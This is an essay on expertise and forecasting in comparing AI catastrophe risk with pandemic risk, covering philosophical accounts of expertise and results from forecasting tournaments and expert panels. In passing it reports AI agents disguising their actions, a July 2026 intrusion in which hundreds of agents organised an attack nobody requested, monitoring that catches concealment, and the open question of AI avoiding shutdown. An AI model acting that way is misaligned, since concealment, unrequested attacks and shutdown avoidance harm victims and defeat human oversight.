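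Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He defines a field by its questions, which may be very narrow, so a degree or a job title doesn't settle who is an expert. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, a reasonable worry because a group gains power by declaring a question its own. AI safety researchers would be doing this if they claimed sole authority over the probability of catastrophe, which depends partly on how governments behave. Ballantyne's definition can be used to resist such claims, since anyone can ask what evidence a question requires and whether the group has it.

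Ballantyne calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for instance, draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The claim about the two dollars is also hybridized, so anyone who assesses it alone is trespassing outside their own field. The economist trespasses on the behaviour of AI agents, the AI researcher on vaccines, and the virologist on both AI and economics. Ballantyne suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions".

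He objects to confident opinions about other fields, but not to investigating them. He thinks trespassers should usually either acquire the missing expertise or confine their confidence to narrower questions, and he considers three excuses for doing neither. A trespasser may say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology, but knowing that a field is worthless is harder than saying so. A trespasser may claim to have conclusive evidence already, but then it is odd that the debate continues. The excuse he expects to hear most often is that skills learned in one field work in another. The Breakthrough Journal essay relied on this excuse when it offered its writers' experience of environmental alarms in place of knowledge of AI.

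Psychologists have found that skills sometimes transfer. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some of them had first heard an explanation of how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth of the target, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. In another study, children read that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and had to say how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, even though they didn't have the information needed to work out his age.

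A generalist's skill in comparing costs and benefits should transfer to AI, because the arithmetic is the same for any danger. The habit of expecting new dangers to resemble old ones is riskier, because it depends on AI being like the earlier cases, and experience with those cases can't establish that it is.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think trespassers can claim relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers accept. But they add that a trespasser must know when and to whom to defer, which includes taking the shape of the experts' debate very seriously. By this standard, the Breakthrough Journal writers trespassed well when they asked their question about AI and warheads, but badly when they ignored the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

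Experts can avoid trespassing by saying only what would follow if another field established a certain fact. Ballantyne counts such a conditional claim as part of the expert's own field. In the invented comparison of DNA screening with AI control research, screening averted 20 deaths per million dollars. Given the example's other figures, an economist can say with full authority that the research is the better purchase if it removes more than 2% of the AI risk. AI specialists can then argue about whether it does. The Forecasting Research Institute took the same approach when it asked economists to forecast growth assuming rapid AI progress.

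### Contributory and interactional expertise

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough knowledge to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who do it. Sociologists who study physicists often reach interactional expertise without being able to run the experiments.

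Collins and Evans apply the distinction to sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the hills. The farmers had long kept sheep near the Sellafield nuclear plant, and they knew how rainwater behaved on the land. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers were contributory experts without certificates, and that the scientists should have added the farmers' knowledge to their own.

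The farmers also owned the sheep, which gave them a separate reason to be heard. To separate the two reasons, Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained much of the right to speak as an interested party, but the farmers would have kept all the expertise. Similarly, everyone has a stake in whether AI or a virus kills millions of people, but a funder can't use that to determine who can estimate the chance of it.

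Collins and Evans argue that scientists lose their special standing outside their own specialism and should count there as ordinary citizens. This rule would remove much of the authority that prominent people now have in the AI debate. A pioneer of neural networks would have no special say on vaccines, and would gain one on AI safety only after working on it. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence, so the restriction would matter in practice.

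The same reasoning can reduce the public's role. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask used for carrying spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this didn't convince them, nothing would. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and rails could have pierced the flask. Few viewers would have known to check for wheels or rails. A public demonstration in which an AI model refuses to help make a weapon has the same weakness, because judging how much the refusal proves requires knowledge of how users get round safeguards, which most of the audience lacks.

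### How an outsider can choose between experts

Dividing up the question doesn't tell a funder what to do when the specialists on one component disagree. *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge between disagreeing experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree, appraisals by other experts, signs of bias, and track records.

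A novice who cannot check experts' technical statements can still learn something by watching them debate. If one AI specialist answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, because people can learn to produce them without knowing the subject. Novices can also use other experts' appraisals, including degrees and professional qualifications. These help less in AI safety than in medicine, because a doctorate in machine learning may have involved no work on safety.

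Counting experts is harder than it looks. Suppose a specialist, X, believes that a certain safeguard works. An outsider should multiply the odds that it works by this ratio:

**chance that X believes it if it works ÷ chance that X believes it if it doesn't**

If a second specialist, Y, agrees with X that the safeguard works, the outsider should multiply the odds again, this time by a ratio for Y. That ratio is the probability that Y would agree if the safeguard works, divided by the probability that Y would agree if it doesn't, given in both cases that X already believes it works. If Y copies X, Y will agree either way, so the ratio is one and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

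This example uses invented numbers. The odds that the safeguard works start out even, and each specialist is three times as likely to believe it works when it does as when it doesn't. If one specialist believes it works, the odds rise to three to one, or a 75% probability. If five specialists test it independently and all believe it works, the odds rise to 243 to one, or 99.6%. If only one of the five tested it and the other four copied the result, the probability stays at 75%.

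Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can add something and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Someone who adopts a colleague's view may have chosen that colleague for good reasons. Independence still matters a great deal in reading surveys of AI risk specialists, because when organisers recruit through professional networks, as Saeri and colleagues and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues partly did, many respondents may have formed their opinions from the same few sources.

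As evidence that interests matter, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a reason to be cautious about an AI company's research on its own safeguards. But a whole field can exaggerate its findings to attract money, and Goldman thinks outsiders will struggle to detect it. The claim about the two dollars is especially vulnerable, because AI safety researchers and pandemic researchers would both like the money. An AI safety researcher who says the next dollar should go to vaccines therefore deserves more attention than one who wants it for AI safety.

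Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an astronomer named. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, though forecasters have records on more ordinary questions.

### Questions that science cannot answer

Some disagreements persist because no available method could settle them. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg calls a question trans-scientific if people can ask it of science but can't answer it with science. One example is whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing this directly, with 95% confidence, would take about eight billion mice.

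Rare disasters pose the same difficulty. Engineers of Weinberg's time estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by tracing how component failures could lead to one, and got figures of around one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted the result because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. A direct check would have meant running perhaps 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even if the estimate were exactly right, there would be a 37% chance of no accident in that time.

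Weinberg also counts predictions about particular people as trans-scientific, such as what the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would do during the Cuban missile crisis. He includes questions of value too, such as which research should be funded first. The claim about the two dollars involves all of these difficulties, because an AI catastrophe would be a rare disaster, its probability depends partly on what a few company heads and politicians decide, and the weights are value judgments.

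Weinberg would settle each part of a dispute by a different procedure. Scientists should answer what they can through experiments and mutual criticism. For factual questions they can't answer, he favours hearings at which opposing experts are cross-examined before a board. Conflicts over values should go to the political process. Scientists in public debates should also say where their science ends. In his example, experts agreed on what would happen if all of a reactor's safety rods failed at a critical moment, so they had authority on that question, but not on whether all the rods could ever fail together, about which they disagreed.

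The range of questions that science can answer may change over time. *Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal that published Weinberg's article of the same name, distinguishes questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. For example, before July 2026 people could only speculate about whether hundreds of AI agents would organise an attack that nobody had asked for. METR can now study the records of one such attack.

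### Dividing up the claim about the two dollars

| Component | Who has relevant knowledge | How an outsider could check it | What is left to public choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pandemic | Epidemiologists for natural outbreaks; biologists and security analysts for deliberate ones | Compare estimates with past outbreaks; ask which steps an attacker would find hardest | How much of a safety margin to demand |
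| Probability of an AI catastrophe | AI safety researchers for how systems behave; political scientists and economists for how governments and companies respond | Examine test results for each step; have specialists who disagree question each other | What to count as a catastrophe, and how cautious to be when estimates differ |
| Size of the harm | Epidemiologists, AI risk specialists, economists | Compare with past pandemics, wars and failures of infrastructure | Which harms to include |
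| Share of the risk removed | Public-health officials and vaccine researchers; AI engineers and testers; policy specialists for laws | Look at trials and emergency exercises; test AI systems with and without the safeguard | How much inconvenience or loss of freedom to accept |
| Cost | Economists, and people who run similar programmes | Compare budgets with what earlier programmes actually spent | Who should pay |
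| Weights | Nobody has final authority; economists can measure what people pay to avoid harm, and philosophers can find contradictions | See whether the stated weights fit the choices people make | The weights themselves |

For example, a funder estimating the risk of an epidemic in a particular year could have used the biologists' estimate, from the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey, of how much a capable AI would raise that risk. The funder could have asked people who test AI models when such an AI would arrive.

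The survey also shows that the categories in the original claim overlap. A safeguard that stops an AI model from helping someone make a virus is both AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and whichever heading a funder counts it under will look better. Expertise in either field wouldn't settle where it belongs. The funder would do better to compare specific programmes instead of the two headings.

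### Whether facts and values separate

The table puts facts in its middle columns and public choices in the last one, but some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate the two. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would require much stronger evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

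AI testers face the same choice when they say whether a model is safe to release. If wrongly calling it safe would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly calling it dangerous, they should call it safe only if they are at least 99% sure. If it would do only nine times as much harm, 90% would be enough. A funder who accepts the testers' verdict that a model is safe also accepts their judgment of how much worse one mistake is than the other, without having seen that judgment.

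Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists can report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and let someone else decide how to act on it. This advice would improve many reports on AI, but it doesn't remove every value judgment. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the figure is correct.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, has since shown that such judgments begin early in research. In one of her cases, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which contained tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours risks a false alarm, while leaving them out risks missing a poison. METR's researchers had to make similar decisions when they judged whether an agent had disguised what it was doing, and they could not have put every borderline record to a public vote.

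In Douglas's view, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they must never take the place of evidence. An AI tester may ask for extra proof of safety because a mistake could kill people, but must not report a model as dangerous in the hope of slowing a company down. Specialists therefore keep their authority over facts despite this objection, but in a weaker form that requires them to disclose the judgments that could change the result. They can often do so by counting the doubtful cases both ways. The funder needs to hear about the choice only if it changes the order of the two programmes.

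Collins and Evans add that finding politics in science is no reason to let in more. In nineteenth-century Edinburgh, local politics influenced what scientists believed they saw in the brain, but it would still have been wrong for them to ask local politicians about anatomy. Similarly, when courts are biased, people normally try to reduce the bias.

Weinberg also doubts the separation, but his reason is that ends and means are "hardly separable", because a political goal has consequences that only scientists can trace and that people must then judge politically. For example, the public may begin by caring only about the number of deaths. If a specialist then explains that the most effective AI safeguard would leave two companies in control of the technology, the public must also decide how much weight to give concentrated power. The public and the specialists therefore have to keep consulting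 each other, because the public cannot set the weights once and leave the rest to specialists.

### The power of whoever combines the parts

Someone still has to combine the specialists' answers, and this person may end up with the authority that the division was meant to spread. If the specialists accept a threefold range for each of four AI components (probability, harm, share removed and cost), choosing the favourable end of every range gives a benefit per dollar 81 times as high as choosing the unfavourable end. Both results fall within the ranges the specialists accept. The Copenhagen panel had this kind of power when it chose one discount rate for every proposal.

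The assembler must also notice connections between components that no specialist is responsible for. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, AI systems are hard to control, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and safety research removes 2% of that chance. In the other, they are easier to control, the chance is 2%, and research removes 10% of it. Research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points in both situations. But if the assembler asks one group for the average chance and another for the average share removed, both can correctly answer 6%, and multiplying their answers gives 0.36 points, almost twice the right figure.

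Collins and Evans propose that when two groups combine their knowledge, only one needs interactional expertise in the other's subject, but only the group that has it can take responsibility for the combination. They want the other group to have a representative who understands both subjects well enough to prevent misrepresentation. An economist could qualify to take that responsibility by learning enough to discuss test results with the people who test AI agents, but not by just reading a summary of the results.

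Experience in a different science may also help. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise. They describe managers of a large physics project who had never done that kind of physics but knew from contributing to other sciences what making a contribution involves. On this account, a former epidemiologist might direct a comparison of AI with other dangers better than someone who had never done research in any science.

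Ballantyne recommends that experts who judge questions outside their own field work with colleagues from that field, who can test their conclusions. He admits that outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a colleague represents the field. In AI, Yoshua Bengio's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is more than 2,000 times Yann LeCun's, so an economist who consulted only one of them could rank the risk very differently depending on which one they chose.

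The assembler can give up much of this power by publishing each component with its source, its range and the reason for the figure chosen. Anyone who disagrees can then change one figure and recalculate, so the assembler's ranking serves as a default and no longer has final authority.

Weinberg's hearings would be a further check, because opposing specialists could question the assembler in front of a board. But Harold Green, a professor who studied nuclear licensing, complained, according to Weinberg, that the public's representatives usually knew less than the company applying for a licence. Hearings on AI would start with the same imbalance, since AI companies hold most of the records. Weinberg still thought public participation had probably helped to make American reactors safer. Soviet pressurised water reactors, which faced no such public scrutiny, had no containment shells until shortly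 before he wrote.

### Where nobody has had feedback

The Cumbrian farmers learned from years of watching their sheep, but nobody has watched an AI catastrophe, so perhaps nobody is an expert on its probability. If so, a funder who gives AI safety researchers authority for estimating it is relying on knowledge they don't have.

Whether anyone is an expert on AI catastrophe depends partly on what expertise is. Goldman thinks experts must hold a substantial body of true beliefs about their field and be able to use it to answer new questions. No one can show that they meet this standard for AI catastrophes. Ballantyne requires only enough evidence and skill, and he counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day though many of his views were mistaken. He also says that experts can recognise when a question in their field is open. By his definition there could be experts on AI catastrophe,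 but the best of them might decline to give a probability.

Supporters of divided authority can reply that the probability has parts, some of which provide feedback. Researchers can find out how often AI agents hide their actions, how often monitoring catches them, and how quickly companies withdraw a faulty model. They can make predictions about each and learn from their errors. The reactor engineers did roughly the same, and Weinberg's criticism of them applies here too, because a list of known routes to catastrophe may leave out the one that matters. Specialists can therefore earn considerable authority over the parts but much less over the total, for which their estimate is evidence but too weak to serve as a default.

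This weakness gives generalists no authority over the total either, because they have no more feedback than the specialists. It also doesn't justify prioritizing pandemics over AI. Natural pandemics have happened many times, but an engineered one that killed millions would be as new as an AI catastrophe. A funder may still prefer to spend money where the evidence is better, but that is a choice about how to treat uncertainty and gives no reason to think the AI danger is smaller.

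Whoever is entitled to choose for the public should decide how much extra protection to buy against an AI catastrophe. Engineers make a similar decision when they are unsure how a new metal will behave, and they usually build the part stronger than they expect to need, as far as the budget allows.

Sometimes a funder can make a disputed estimate matter less. Weinberg describes a dispute over how much radiation a nuclear plant could safely release. Scientists never measured the harm at the permitted level, but engineers learned to build reactors that released a hundredth of that level or less, and regulators were lowering the limit to match. An AI safeguard that was worth its price at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would also be worth it at 10%, provided it removed the same share of the risk, so a funder could buy it without deciding which specialists were right.

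## Whether specialists or generalists forecast more accurately

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting the kind of track records that Goldman wanted novices to consult, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them. A typical question asked whether a country's growth rate, or a governing party's share of seats, would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts answered questions about regions they studied and regions they didn't, so Tetlock could see how much specialised knowledge helped.

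Specialist knowledge improved forecasts very little. As a group, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a probability of one third, and clearly worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They were hardly more accurate about their own region than well-read experts on other regions. Habits of thought made more difference. People who explained most events with a single big idea did worse than people who drew on many ideas, and they did especially badly on long-range questions about their own subject.

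Tetlock's study gives only limited support to the case for generalists. His outsiders were political experts forecasting an unfamiliar part of politics. When he gave similar questions to Berkeley undergraduates with short briefings, they did much worse than the experts. Forecasters evidently need some knowledge of a subject, but beyond a certain point, additional knowledge stops helping. The study can't show whether an economist who follows AI in the newspapers has reached that point.

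Tetlock's later tournaments, which identified the superforecasters, used the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the square of the gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 70% forecast of something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower is better. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters when each group's forecasts are combined. It also notes that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, and that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems. Whether the World Health Organization will declare an emergency by December is a question with a clear answer, unlike how much of the AI risk a research programme would remove.

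### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 participants forecast the largest dangers to humanity. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in a particular danger, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes four stages of forecasting. Participants first made their own forecasts. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and could revise. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, the merged teams saw other teams' forecasts and arguments, and everyone could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

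The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. They couldn't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so for later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn money by predicting what other participants will say.

Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

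| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain ("extinction") | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts, of whom there were only 29, gave an estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times that of the 88 superforecasters. Specialists and superforecasters also disagreed about other dangers, but by less. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median estimate was 6% among specialists of all kinds and 1% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so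 part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is in general.

The superforecasters' answers also imply a ranking of AI and nuclear weapons, which depends on the size of the disaster. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

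The disagreement over probability had little effect on how participants would spend money. When the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that was not yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the time.

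The choice of group can matter more in other calculations. In his report, Clancy considers whether speeding up science is worth the danger that someone will use the results to engineer a deadly virus. He calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the specialists' figures should not want faster science if they think the long-run future is worth more than a century of today's welfare. If they accepted the superforecasters' figures instead, they would have to value the future far more highly to reach the same conclusion.

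### Why so few participants changed their minds

Four months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were trying to confirm what they already believed. People can do that more comfortably when they won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits this explanation.

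The result also fits an explanation more flattering to the most worried participants. Someone who thinks the danger will come from AI systems far more capable than those of 2030 should expect little unusual in the next few years and extraordinary change over the following few decades. However, Karger and colleagues also found that the most worried participants overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run. That mistake is harder to explain by their theory of how AI will develop, and suggests that they misjudged how persuasive their view was.

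Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though there were only five of those experts. If skill at reciprocal scoring reflected skill at long-range forecasting, this would favour the low estimates. But Hadshar cautions, with good reason, that the superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

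It is also unclear how much the experts knew about machine learning. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was among those more worried about AI. McCluskey "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", although he met only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought that having 59 questions left too little time to debate the few that mattered, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

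Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Because that movement has long taken AI extinction seriously, self-selection could have raised the experts' estimates. But the much larger survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* had a median estimate of 5% for a somewhat broader outcome, so the tournament experts' 3% was not obviously too high to represent the profession.

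The wording of the question may have mattered more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute staff member expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly formed a view beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

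### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and specialists answering within their own field were almost equally accurate on the 38 short-run questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The tournament's best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the middle person in a ranking of 100 people and the person seven places higher, and the difference was not statistically significant.

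Both groups forecast much more accurately than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Both results match those of Tetlock's study. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

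The near-tie in the overall scores conceals a difference on AI. Participants had forecast how well AI systems would do on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). They had also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Both groups had considered all four results unlikely:

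| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models produced all of them, so the strength of the evidence is probably closer to that of a single result than to the ratio of about 65 to one that comes from multiplying them together. The specialists still have a real advantage on the question they ought to know most about. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when someone outside the field could easily have mistaken recent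 progress for hype.

Technical specialists' knowledge of AI may not explain this advantage. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. AI specialists may have understood language models better, or people who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it and have been lucky in one of these two cases.

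### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

Clancy, who wrote before these results came in, thought the tournament's forecasts should be the default until someone gave reasons to reject them. He leaned towards the superforecasters' lower estimates. A natural reason to do so is that superforecasters have proved accurate on other questions, so they deserve more trust on a question nobody can check.

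In its 2025 scoring, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this reasoning by comparing each participant's accuracy on the short-run questions with their estimates of long-run dangers. The correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not rate the risks consistently higher or lower than the least accurate quarter did.

These results therefore don't support generalists who argue that good forecasters are calmer about AI and that everyone else should calm down, or specialists who argue that the people who understood events best were the most alarmed. Four related results are also a thin basis for a specialist to argue that only the AI questions should count and that the experts did better on those. Someone could correctly expect an AI to solve olympiad problems by 2025 and still be badly wrong about whether a later AI would try to kill people, or whether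 anyone would stop it.

Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions despite this result. A test with 38 questions, many of them about things that hardly changed, measures skill poorly, which tends to hide any correlation. The Institute says only that short-run accuracy provides limited evidence so far. But anyone who weights long-range forecasts by past performance is assuming a connection that these data do not show.

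More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would be a second major result in the experts' favour. It would still concern what AI can do, which was not the main source of disagreement about extinction.

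### What 22 people could not settle

The clearest evidence about that disagreement comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which describes a smaller project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Institute chose 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists.

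Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's views well. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 0.10%, and the worried group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate explained little of even that small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

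The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

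An example from the project shows why even a good crux usually changes a forecast so little. A worried participant starts at 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is (0.2 × 6.2) + (0.8 × 29.7) = 25%, the starting estimate. The large fall is possible, but there is an 80% chance that the participant will end up slightly more worried than before.

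Sceptics would also be moved by different evidence than the worried group. They would be swayed more by the appearance of lethal technologies and real examples of AI systems seeking power, while the worried group cared more about progress in research on preventing misalignment. The Hugging Face intrusion is some of the real-world evidence that sceptics asked for, but METR's investigation did not find that the agents were trying to copy themselves or avoid being switched off, so the main question dividing the groups remains open.

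The two groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. But they disagreed by centuries about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

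According to the Institute, four questions divided the two groups: how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. An AI researcher has relevant knowledge of the first two. The difficulty of killing everyone depends more on biology, weapons and geography, and society's response is largely a question for political scientists. Most of the disagreement therefore did not come from one group knowing technical facts that the other didn't.

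The four questions rested on the same choice of base rate that divided Cowen and Alexander. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group started from what more intelligent species had done to others. The 22 participants spent weeks on this disagreement and made no more progress than Cowen and Alexander had.

The Institute picked people for their extreme disagreement, so the gap of 20 points doesn't measure how far apart typical specialists and generalists are. Some of the sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Someone who thinks so might support much the same precautions as a person who puts the risk at 25%, and better forecasting would do little to change which precautions either of them wants.

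### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament and the collaboration both predate the recent acceleration in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. More than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer a new set of questions roughly every month. The experts include computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and policy researchers, so researchers can compare forecasts from several kinds of specialist.

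These groups' forecasts have been hard to distinguish. In the first three surveys, the Institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups on questions about AI progress and found significant differences in 32, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20. Each group had between 68 and 119 people, so the tests could have missed modest differences, but they do not support the common belief that economists expect much less of AI than engineers do. Where superforecasters and experts disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress, as they had in 2022.

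AI has already exceeded some of these forecasts. In 2025, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated.

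Comparing median forecasts of AI's programming ability also hides the fact that some of the boldest individual forecasts came from generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports low median forecasts for the harder problems in a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro, and says that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of those problems by 2030.

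People who build AI can overestimate its progress as well as underestimate it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds advanced models, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and it did not.

In a survey of April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to affect society more than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that AI will outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at some point this century, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. A three-year difference means little for forecasts this distant, but superforecasters were no longer the group that expected slower progress.

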